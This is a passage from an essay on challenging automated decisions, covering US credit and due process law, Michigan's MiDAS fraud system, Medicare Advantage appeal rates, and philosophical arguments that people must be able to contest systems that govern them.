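American law gives borrowers a detailed procedure for challenging facts. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a borrower can dispute an entry free of charge, and the credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. The bureau must send the dispute to the company that supplied the entry, and correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. If the bureau keeps the entry, the borrower can add a short statement to her file. She can also dispute the entry directly with the supplier, or sue a bureau that fails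 to investigate reasonably.

The rule about unverifiable entries favours the borrower. She doesn't have to prove that she never owed the furniture shop money if the shop can't confirm that she did. Under Robodebt, by contrast, people had to disprove debts that the government had not established.

The dispute procedure covers only the applicant's credit file. The lender does not have to reopen its decision, so she has to apply again, perhaps after the car she wanted has been sold. She also can't use the procedure to challenge the weights in her score.

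### Due process and decisions by the state

People have stronger rights when an American public body makes the decision. The Constitution forbids the government to take someone's property without due process, and the Supreme Court treats welfare benefits as property once a person qualifies for them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York had stopped people's welfare payments before giving them a hearing. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting for it.

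The Court required notice with reasons, an impartial decision-maker, and a chance for recipients to present their case and question witnesses against them. These protections cover much of what the applicant would want from her lender. But the constitutional guarantee binds only governments, so she can't use it against a bank, and a driver can't use it against Uber.

Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* limited the principle. The government had ended George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Court found that a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because the benefits did not depend on financial need and the evidence was mainly medical. It told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interests, including cost.

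The outcome of this test can depend on the error rate. Suppose an agency plans to cut benefits for 1,000 people, and a wrong cut costs each person $6,000. Hearings for everyone would cost $400,000. If 200 cuts are wrong and hearings catch 150 of them, the hearings save people $900,000. If only 40 are wrong and hearings catch 30, they save $180,000, less than they cost. Judges don't decide cases by this arithmetic, which leaves out hardship, but they need some idea of how often the system is wrong. An agency that has made its decisions hard to challenge may have little evidence of its mistakes, and may believe it makes few.

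#### Idaho's care budgets

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the software that Idaho used to set their care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Many budgets had fallen sharply, and the state at first refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking cuts, because the state's notices did not properly explain them.

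The claimants' lawyers eventually obtained the formula and had experts examine it. The state had discarded most of the records it had collected to build the tool because they were incomplete or contained errors. In 2016 the trial judge held that the tool arbitrarily deprived people of their property and violated due process. The challenge was unusual because it reached the rule as well as its effect on one person. It took a class action and several years, and any recipient would have struggled to manage it alone.

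#### Houston's teachers

Houston's school district rated teachers with software that estimated their effect on pupils' test results, and used low scores as a reason to dismiss them. The software company kept its method secret, so teachers could not recalculate their own scores. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis cost money and could change other teachers' scores.

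In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores for errors. He rejected their argument that the method was too inaccurate to be constitutional, reasoning that governments may use blunt tools that bear some rational relation to a legitimate aim. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

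The case shows how the law can distinguish a wrong score from a poor rule. Teachers whose pupils' results were mistakenly credited to a colleague have a good claim to check the calculation, but those who think test results are a bad measure of teaching will usually have to persuade the district or its voters.

### Appeals in California and Colorado

Some American states are extending rights to challenge private-sector decisions. Under California's new rules, people can generally opt out of the use of automated technology to make significant decisions about them. A business does not have to offer this opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who understands the system's output, considers the information they provide and has the authority to overturn the decision.

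The business chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal, so a person who wants software kept out of the decision may get only an appeal afterwards. A business can avoid both duties to job and university applicants if it uses the technology only to assess them, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An applicant who is misjudged for some other reason may then have no appeal under these rules. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay.

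Colorado passed a broad AI statute in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new statute covers technology that materially influences important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Someone who receives an adverse result can correct false personal data and ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, as far as commercially reasonable. The attorney general must write detailed rules and enforce the statute, and individuals cannot sue under it. How much review people get will depend largely on what counts as "commercially reasonable", since a company that makes thousands of small decisions could argue that reviewing each one costs too much.

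### What counts as a decision in Australia

Australians can appeal many government decisions to a tribunal, which can usually reconsider the facts and substitute its own decision. They can also ask a court to rule on whether a decision was lawful. The courts eventually considered the averaging rule itself in the Robodebt litigation. These general rights to challenge government decisions do not cover an ordinary refusal by a bank.

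A right to challenge a decision depends on a decision having been made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to excuse him from interest if he paid a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office then said it had not agreed to drop the interest. The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two to one, holding that there was no decision because no official had gone through a mental process of deciding to drop the interest. The taxpayer wanted to rely on the letter, but the same reasoning could block someone who wants to challenge an automated refusal. Some statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision.

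A 2026 bill addresses automated administrative action by government agencies. The Privacy Act's new duty to disclose automated decision-making is separate and gives people no way to appeal a decision.

### What each law reaches

In the table, "can raise it" means the person can make the objection, but the law gives the reviewer no clear standard for judging it.

| Law | Facts | Inference | Application of the rule | The rule | Use of automation |
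|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 16 | Yes | Rarely | No | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Can raise it | Yes | Can raise it | Yes, outside the exceptions |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes | Can raise it | Yes | If it infringes the worker's rights | Yes, for restricting or closing accounts |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes | Can raise it | Yes | Can raise it | Mainly for sensitive data |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Yes | No | No | No | No |
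| US due process (public bodies only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it is arbitrary | No |
| California, from 2027 | Yes | Can raise it | Yes | Can raise it | Yes, unless the business offers an appeal or is exempt |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes | Through human review | Through human review | Can raise it | No |
| Australian review of public decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it is unlawful | If no law authorises it |

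## Human review and what happens when people challenge decisions

The applicant writes to tell the lender that the missed payment to the furniture shop isn't hers, and the lender passes her letter to an employee. This gives her a human reviewer, which several of the laws require. Whether she gets the loan depends on what that employee can see and do.

### What makes a review meaningful

Human review means that a person examines an automated decision and has the authority and information to change it. In practice, the reviewer also needs enough time and must be willing to depart from the software's output.

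| What the reviewer needs | How a lender could withhold it |
|---|---|
| Authority | Its system doesn't let her approve anyone who scores below 10 |
| Information | She sees the score and the pass mark but not the file |
| Time | She has to close 15 cases an hour |
| Willingness | She has to justify every approval to her manager, but no refusals |

Even with full authority, enough time and an open mind, an employee who sees only the score would confirm the refusal, because the applicant scored 0 and the pass mark is 10. Like the explanations, the score can't show that one of the missed payments belongs to someone else.

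Seeing the credit file would give the reviewer limited help, because it lists the furniture shop but doesn't show whose debt it was. A reviewer who works only from the software's data can notice that somebody applied the rule wrongly, but she will rarely notice a false record. To catch one, she needs the applicant's letter and an answer from the shop.

### What reviewers do in practice

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information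 themselves.

Green argues that most of the evidence shows people can't reliably review automated decisions. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A high rate of overrides therefore doesn't show that human review is effective.

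Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a faulty system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. He would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

Later experiments partly support him. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some decided alone. Others got advice from an AI system and were told whether it took gender and nationality into account or ignored both. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

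The experiment, however, made it hard for the professionals to judge independently of the software. They saw only the characteristics that the software could use, so they had no other evidence to weigh against it. They also earned more if the person they chose performed well, and the discriminatory model predicted performance more accurately (about 92 per cent against 85). A real lender might create the same incentive.

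In a field experiment at a selective American university, admissions officers showed much more independence from algorithmic scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two equally accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10. They randomly chose which model's score the officer saw for each of 19,545 applications. The models gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants, but applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when the officer saw the more favourable score.

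These officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no cutoff depended on the score. The result shows that they were hard to sway, but not that they were right, since an officer who ignored every score, including the useful ones, would have produced the same result.

The best evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from child welfare. Lee and colleagues cite research on hotline workers who used a risk score to decide which reports to investigate. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown on the screen was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, also reports that some judges outperform the algorithm's recommendations.

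The studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but they fit the example of the employee who sees only the score. People seem to perform best compared with software when they have information it lacks.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In 2013 Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. It could find someone guilty of fraud and demand repayment with a penalty, without an official looking at the case. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes people who lost wages, cars and homes as a result. When claimants began to challenge the findings, their lawyers discovered that the state had no evidence of fraud.

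According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), the state had re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases flagged by MiDAS in a first, partial review, and found no fraud in 20,965 of those it re-examined. News reports often say that MiDAS was wrong 93 per cent of the time, a figure that comes from this review.

A fuller review followed in August 2017. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for every unappealed fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015.

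| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both together | 62,784 | About 70% |

Human investigators failed to catch about 9,900 false findings of fraud. The error rate was about half as high in the cases they reviewed, but they may have received stronger cases to begin with, so the comparison can't show whether their review reduced errors.

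Some people still owed money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid them, but they had not meant to cheat. In others, MiDAS had made much the same error as Robodebt, assigning quarterly wages to weeks in which people hadn't earned them.

Only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7 per cent of the total, had gone through appeals. The state corrected the rest in a review it carried out under pressure from politicians, lawyers and the press.

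### Why a high success rate is not an error rate

The largest recent set of appeal figures comes from Medicare Advantage, the private health insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. For many treatments, the doctor needs the insurer's approval in advance. Insurers use software, including AI, for some of this work, but staff also refuse requests, and the published figures don't separate refusals by software from refusals by staff.

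*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 7.7 per cent of requests that year, or 4.1 million. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

The figures are starker for nursing care after a hospital stay. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. Patients appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. An industry group told MedCity News (2026) that the data were old and that plans had since dropped more than 15 per cent of their approval requirements in Medicare Advantage.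 Dropping requirements should reduce the number of refusals, but it doesn't make the remaining refusals more accurate.

These numbers do not show that insurers get 80 or 95 per cent of refusals wrong. An example with two invented lenders shows why. Each refuses 1,000 people and has a reviewer who always reaches the right answer.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 800 |
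| Challenges to wrong refusals | 80 | 80 |
| Challenges to correct refusals | 20 | 20 |
| Success rate of challenges | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 20 | 720 |

Two lenders could both report that 10 per cent of refused applicants appealed and 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, even if 10 per cent of lender A's refusals were wrong and 80 per cent of lender B's were. This would happen if most of the wrongly refused people appealed at lender A but few did at lender B.

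In general, if a is the share of refusals that people appeal, s the success rate of those appeals and u the rate at which the others would have succeeded, then the share of all refusals that would not survive an appeal is

a × s + (1 − a) × u

In Medicare Advantage in 2024, 11.5 per cent of denials were appealed and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded, so about 9 per cent of all denials were overturned. Nobody knows how many of the unappealed denials would also have been overturned on appeal. The total share could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if none would have been, to 98 per cent, if all would have been.

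An appeal can also succeed even if the original refusal was reasonable. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

A random sample of all refusals can be used to estimate how often refusals are wrong, regardless of who appeals. The inspector general's office once had experts check 250 refusals, and the physical therapists' association reports that 13 per cent were wrong (APTA, 2022). The sample came from 15 large insurers in 2019, according to the hospitals' association (AHA, 2022). That year patients appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals and won more than eight in ten appeals, so insurers reversed 6 or 7 per cent of all refusals. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, appeals would have corrected only about half of the errors.

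People who appeal don't always have stronger cases than people who don't. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of the unemployment decisions that came before them. About 70 per cent of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed turned out to be wrong. The two figures cover different kinds of decision, but they show that not appealing can't be taken as agreement.

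The success rate also depends on who checks the insurer's decision on an appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that, among large insurers in 2025, 67 per cent of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, against 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three in which a rejected appeal goes automatically to an independent body. The inspector general has suggested that this leads insurers to examine the first appeal more carefully. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate the first half of the formula from the new data.

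### Who challenges and who doesn't

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that only 6 per cent of people sued over a debt in Los Angeles respond. If they don't, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court attorneys check the creditor's papers. These are ordinary lawsuits, but the attorneys' check resembles the review of an automated refusal.

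The attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages about 55 pages. Trained law students who checked 188 approved cases took about 14 minutes per case. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent and reduced the sum in 10 per cent, and that 32 per cent contained errors the creditor should have had to fix first.

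Rushed reviews probably do the most harm to people whose appeals are valid. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) looked at 27 appeals on an e-commerce platform. Reviewers took an average of 4.9 investigative steps in the appeals that succeeded and 2 in the others. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern holds, the easiest way for a reviewer to meet a case quota is to reject appeals.

It can be sensible not to contest a wrong decision. Suppose an agency wrongly demands $400 from a woman, and she has an even chance of winning an appeal that would cost her $250 in lost wages. On average she would gain $200 and lose $250 by appealing, so she pays the debt. Green adds that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for review, and that review often comes after the harm is done. In Michigan, many people spent the money the state eventually returned on legal fees from their appeals.

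A challenge is more likely to be worth its cost when people act together. If 1,000 people face the same false demand, they stand to lose $400,000 between them, which could justify hiring a lawyer and an expert to examine the system. A group can also see a pattern that no member could see alone, as the French drivers who complained about Uber did. Unions have played the same role. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers supported by the App Drivers and Couriers Union, finding that Uber had not shown that its human review of several dismissals was much more than symbolic.

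Group action is slow and leaves people out. MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but about 3,000 shared Michigan's $20 million settlement almost nine years after the case began. The settlement covered only people who had to pay, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to give their side (Michigan Public, 2023).

Advocates sometimes achieve more from inside an agency. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reports that Steve Gray, who had helped expose MiDAS as an advocate for claimants, became director of Michigan's unemployment agency in 2019. He resigned the following year.

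### Whether a chance to object makes a decision seem fair

People may value a chance to respond to a decision even when it doesn't change the result. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 267 people who judged an automated loan decision. Some versions of the scenario included an explanation, some a human overseer and some a way to contest the result. The chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did.

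In a 2020 study, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave social media users several ways to appeal against the automated removal of content. None made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal. Many participants used the appeal to object to the purpose of the moderation, its inconsistency or the use of software, which an appeal about one post was unlikely to settle.

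The form of the review may explain part of the difference. In a 2022 study by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, people preferred quick reviews, done by a human, that they could take part in. The job seekers in the 2026 hiring experiment also cared about more than catching errors.

None of these experiments measured whether appeals corrected any errors. A lender could answer every complaint politely, reject them all and still seem fairer than a competitor with no complaints desk. Another lender could audit its records without telling customers and correct a thousand files that mixed up people with the same name, but none of those customers would feel that anyone had listened. They would still be better off than the first lender's customers, so satisfaction surveys can't replace checking the decisions.

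### One case or the whole system

When the applicant wins, the lender can correct more or less of what went wrong.

| What the lender changes | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| Its decision | The applicant, this time |
| The record, at the credit bureau as well | The applicant, at every lender that uses the bureau |
| The rule that matched debts to files by name alone | Everyone who shares a name with a debtor |
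| The model it trained on the mismatched files | Future applicants whose scores those files distorted |

Reversing the individual decision is usually the easiest correction, and it ends the complaint. But a decision-maker that does only this can reverse thousands of decisions and keep making the same mistake. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than eight in ten appealed refusals in every year from 2019 to 2024. That share might have been expected to fall if the insurers were learning from their reversals. It could also have stayed high because doctors kept leaving out documents, so an insurer needs to record the reason for each reversal.

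In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) offers an explanation for why agencies don't change the rule. He compared six state and county systems at several points in time, scoring features such as the quality of appeals and who pays for mistakes. Every system had elements of both support and control, but none moved towards support under ordinary budget pressure. Dedyaev argues that agencies can count the money they save and the fraud they detect, but not the crises they prevent by helping people. New York's labour department announced that it had prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, then could not document the figure for the state's auditor.

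Dedyaev thinks the decisive choice is who is harmed by an error. With MiDAS, it was the claimant. Los Angeles County uses similar predictions to offer help to people at risk of homelessness, so a mistaken prediction mostly means the county helps someone who would have managed anyway. People the predictions miss still go without that help, although Dedyaev's scheme gives this less attention.

Six cases scored by one researcher can't establish a general law. Dedyaev also contrasts the single decision that launched MiDAS with the nine years it took to reverse it. This slightly oversimplifies the history, because the agency made changes in 2015 and much of the remaining time went on compensation. Even so, making the accusations was much easier than repairing the damage.

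Publishing more about a system doesn't necessarily give anyone the power to correct it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that Canada's federal AI register offers visibility without contestability. A citizen can look up which systems the government runs, but she can't use the register to challenge a decision about her. North Carolina's framework tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right.

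US federal guidance from 2024 required agencies to tell people about the use of AI and to offer appeals. The 2025 guidance that replaced it kept the appeals requirement but dropped the notice requirement, so people may have a right to appeal without knowing that an agency used AI.

### Designs for contestable systems

In 2022, Kars Alfrink and colleagues proposed designing automated systems from the start so that people can challenge their decisions. Their framework combines safeguards against harmful outputs, controls that let people intervene in a decision, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outsiders to examine the system. They drew these features from earlier research and did not test whether they correct more errors.

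Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026, is more specific. A rejected job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer says that it recorded four months of experience and wanted twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it. Thornhill also asks for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and for reviewers to record what they considered during the review, which would help a court tell whether they had actually reviewed the decision or just signed off on it. These proposals are also untested.

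Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant for reviewers of debt cases. It checks a creditor's papers against each legal requirement and highlights the passages it relied on, so that the reviewer can verify them. In a controlled study, 66 law students were 6 per cent more accurate and 26 per cent faster with the assistant than without it. The students had more time than court staff do, so the effect in a busy court could differ. The assistant works from the creditor's own filings, so it would not detect that a well-documented debt belonged to someone else with the same name as the defendant.

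The other tool looks for errors without waiting for a complaint. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks hiring decisions by how much bias seems to have affected each one, so that staff can review the worst first. Reviewing the top 5 per cent found 55 per cent of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6 per cent for a random sample of the same size. This could help employers reach people who would never have appealed. But the method searches for one known kind of harm, and a random sample is still better for finding kinds nobody has thought to look for.

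## Legitimacy: the argument that the governed must be able to answer back

There are two arguments for hearing job applicants' complaints even if a bias audit can find wronged applicants before they complain and the employer can correct its mistakes without involving them. The first is that applicants know things an audit misses. The second is that people have a right to check a power that decides their prospects, even when those who hold it are using it well. This second argument concerns legitimacy, which a power has when those who hold it exercise it rightfully.

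Legitimacy differs from acceptance. *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* (Waldman, 2019) cites the legal scholar Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept an authority's decisions if it follows fair procedures and lets them be heard. But people might also accept a lender that politely rejects every complaint, and their acceptance wouldn't give it the right to treat them this way.

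### The argument

1. Automated decision systems exercise power over people's opportunities.
2. Such power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can check its exercise.
3. These systems act on representations that can be wrong in ways the system cannot detect and the decision subject sometimes can.
4. The decision subject can check the power only by inspecting her representation and challenging it with effect.
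5. Therefore, governing people in this way without inspection and challenge lacks legitimacy.

Challenging with effect means contestation, so a complaints form that nobody reads doesn't count. The argument combines claims from several writers, none of whom defends all of it in this form. Its conclusion is that a system is legitimate only if people can inspect and challenge it, but meeting this condition doesn't guarantee legitimacy.

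The word "check" could mean that a woman checks the decision about her, or that citizens together check the system that made it. A newspaper investigation is a collective check and may do nothing for the woman. Premise 4 is about individual checks, so a critic can accept premise 2 as a claim about citizens collectively and still reject the conclusion.

### Do private companies have this kind of power?

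A lender that turns down an applicant can say that it is only choosing its customers, as a plumber does. It doesn't tax or imprison her, and she has no more claim to its money than to her neighbour's. On this view, a lender doesn't need legitimacy as a government does, as long as it obeys the law.

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. The lender has power over the applicant by this definition, but so does a neighbour who refuses to lend her a ladder. Lazar applies stricter standards to governing, which means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. A ride-hailing platform with a minimum rating clearly governs, but it is less clear that a lender does.

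Lazar writes mainly about "algorithmic intermediaries", systems that stand between people, as Uber's does between drivers and passengers. He excludes software that only informs a decision, such as the tools judges use for bail and agencies use to allocate resources. His account therefore doesn't directly cover a welfare agency's scoring system, though few people would deny that the agency has power.

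Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, sets a different boundary. She argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected, and that this interest is strong enough to create rights in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. These include private institutions that distribute goods to which people have a claim of justice, because people can't reasonably be expected to go without such goods in order to stay out.

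The test is therefore how much a person would lose by leaving. A refusal harms an applicant much less if a second lender will give her the same loan for slightly more. If both lenders buy their scores from the same credit bureau, the bureau may have more power over her than either lender does, although it lends nothing. Competition gives her little protection against the bureau because its customers are the lenders.

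Vredenburgh's example of Kyle Behm shows how rejections by several employers can shut someone out of a type of work, even though each employer could say it was only choosing its staff. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result.

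Premise 1 therefore seems false for a small lender with many independent competitors, but it is true for state agencies, dominant platforms, and bureaus or testing companies whose results different organisations use to judge the same person.

### Whether good results are enough

*Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) recommends judging automated decisions by their results, partly because the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. If a system makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, being able to check it may seem unimportant.

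In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill. Pettit calls this domination. Similarly, a platform may treat a driver fairly for years and still be able to close her account at any time without hearing her side.

In *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2004) applies the same concern to government, arguing that democracy needs a means of contestation as well as elections. He observes that few people would call a country democratic if its elections were faultless but its courts were not independent. In a lecture handout, Pettit (2024) points out that ancient Athens had hardly any elections, and that its democracy was meant to keep citizens from living under unconstrained power. Pettit is writing about states, so applying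 his argument to a private platform extends it.

Lazar reaches a similar conclusion from a different idea of freedom. He aims to reduce the risk of wrongful interference, not to remove every possibility of domination, which he thinks is neither possible nor desirable. He imagines that A governs B, C and D and uses this power for good ends. If nothing constrains A, the others still run the risk that A will stop. If they disagree with A about which ends are good, A's view prevails because A has the power. Lazar allows exceptions for rare emergencies.

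The point about disagreement seems the stronger of the two. Better engineering can make mistakes less likely, but it can't resolve disagreement about what counts as one. A lender may consider it a good result to refuse 90 reliable borrowers in order to avoid ten defaults, but those borrowers may disagree.

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), thinks the legitimacy of a public decision depends on both its results and the procedure behind it. If only results mattered, officials could mistreat witnesses whenever this produced more accurate verdicts, and if only procedure mattered, a respectful process would be legitimate even if it clearly led to bad decisions. He argues that people must be able to participate in and understand public decision-making, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits their ability to do either. Citizens must be able to examine the factors a system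 uses, even if they know it tends to get good results.

However, Danaher also weighs this loss against benefits such as better tax collection and, possibly, less biased decisions. Premise 2 allows no such weighing. A more cautious version would be that the lack of a check always counts against a system's legitimacy, and normally makes the system illegitimate if the decision-maker could reasonably provide one. This version is easier to defend, and most systems that nobody can challenge would still be illegitimate under it.

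#### Human decisions are opaque too

A loan officer may not know why she distrusted an applicant, and people have complained about opaque bureaucracies for at least a century. Vredenburgh accepts this. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. never learns the charge against him, and applies her argument to any opaque institution, whether or not it uses software. The objection therefore gives a reason to demand more of human officials, but it does not refute premise 2.

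Software can still make things worse. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron found that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when translating them into code, where the public and the courts can't review the changes. Some systems keep no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. When a claimant gets a hearing, the officer may presume the computer is right. Waldman repeats Citron's example of Colorado's benefits system, which made hundreds of thousands of incorrect eligibility decisions after its launch in September 2004.

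Lazar adds that governments usually have to publish laws for the laws to work, since people can't obey a rule they have never heard of. A platform can enforce a rule it has never announced by closing accounts, so when rules are enforced by software, someone has to make them public deliberately.

In another respect software is easier to check than a person. A tester can submit an application twice, changing one fact the second time, whereas a loan officer would remember the first application. But the tester needs the decision-maker's permission, or a law that makes permission unnecessary.

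*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies to Danaher. It argues that opacity takes away legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense. Although software can't owe a claimant an answer, the agency that runs it can, and buying the software doesn't remove that obligation.

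Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), call it "agency laundering" when people hand a task to a technology in a way that obscures their own responsibility for the results. They apply the idea to Uber's management of drivers, among other cases. Legitimacy is best understood as a property of the organisation's power, so a manager can't escape premise 2 by blaming the computer.

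### Auditors and individuals

Premise 3 relies on what the decision subject knows, but audits often find more errors than individuals do. Michigan corrected most of its false fraud findings through its own review and few through appeals. A driver can suspect that her passengers are prejudiced, but showing it requires a study of many drivers.

The comparison depends on the kind of error. Suppose a credit bureau holds a million files, and 20,000 of them contain a debt that belongs to someone else.

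| Method | Files corrected |
|---|---|
| Auditors check 1,000 files at random | About 20 |
| One in ten of the people affected reads her file and disputes the debt | 2,000 |
| Auditors discover that the bureau matches debts by name alone, and it rematches every file | Up to 20,000 |

The random check gives a good estimate of the error rate, about 2 per cent, but leaves almost all the wrong files uncorrected. Disputes correct more of them, although nine in ten people never make one. Finding a shared cause corrects the most. But if the errors have 20,000 different causes, such as a shop assistant typing a wrong digit, there is no common rule to fix, and the people concerned are most likely to notice the errors.

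Even a careful matching rule can fail. Rubel and colleagues discuss Catherine Taylor, an American whose background checks confused her with a woman who faced drug charges. The two women had the same name and date of birth, so software that compared both details would still have matched them, but Taylor knew at once that the charges weren't hers.

The objection doesn't refute premise 3, which is only that the decision subject sometimes has information the system lacks. But it does show that individual challenges are not enough. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, as well as that individuals should have meaningful opportunities to challenge adverse decisions.

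### Letting someone else do the checking

Perhaps the person subject to a decision doesn't need to check it herself. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that those who exercise power owe explanations first to the political community. Being able to account for their decisions in general matters more than explaining every decision. A regulator could receive such an account without the claimant having to do anything.

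This is attractive because individual rights favour people with time, confidence and education. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator. Vredenburgh imagines other versions of Behm whose fathers weren't lawyers, and concludes that most would never have complained. If a lender corrects only the files of people who write good letters, the right to challenge may even widen the gap between them and everyone else.

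Contesting a decision can also be expensive, because an expert may be the only person who can persuade a hearing officer that a computer is wrong. Citron points out that the American due process test, which weighs the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefits, handles this expense badly. Deciphering a system is a large one-time cost, but the benefit is spread across all the wrong decisions that the work would correct. A judge who considers only one claimant's case may therefore refuse to pay for an expert, even if the same flaw affects thousands of people.

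Vredenburgh proposes giving people free experts and advocates. She describes an Indiana pilot programme that automated welfare eligibility decisions. Claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing. An adviser who sees many such notices can also spot a pattern. If a hundred people in Behm's position reported their rejections to the same office, its advisers might work out that one test was behind them all.

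Danaher warns, however, that if only a technical elite can understand a system, deferring to that elite replaces rule by algorithm with rule by the knowledgeable, which he also considers objectionable. It therefore matters whom the expert works for. A lawyer or union representative acts at the driver's request, uses facts she supplies, and may get her account restored, whereas a regulator chooses its own cases. The Dutch authority's fine against Uber did not compensate any driver for lost earnings, and Australian officials deceived the ombudsman who examined Robodebt.

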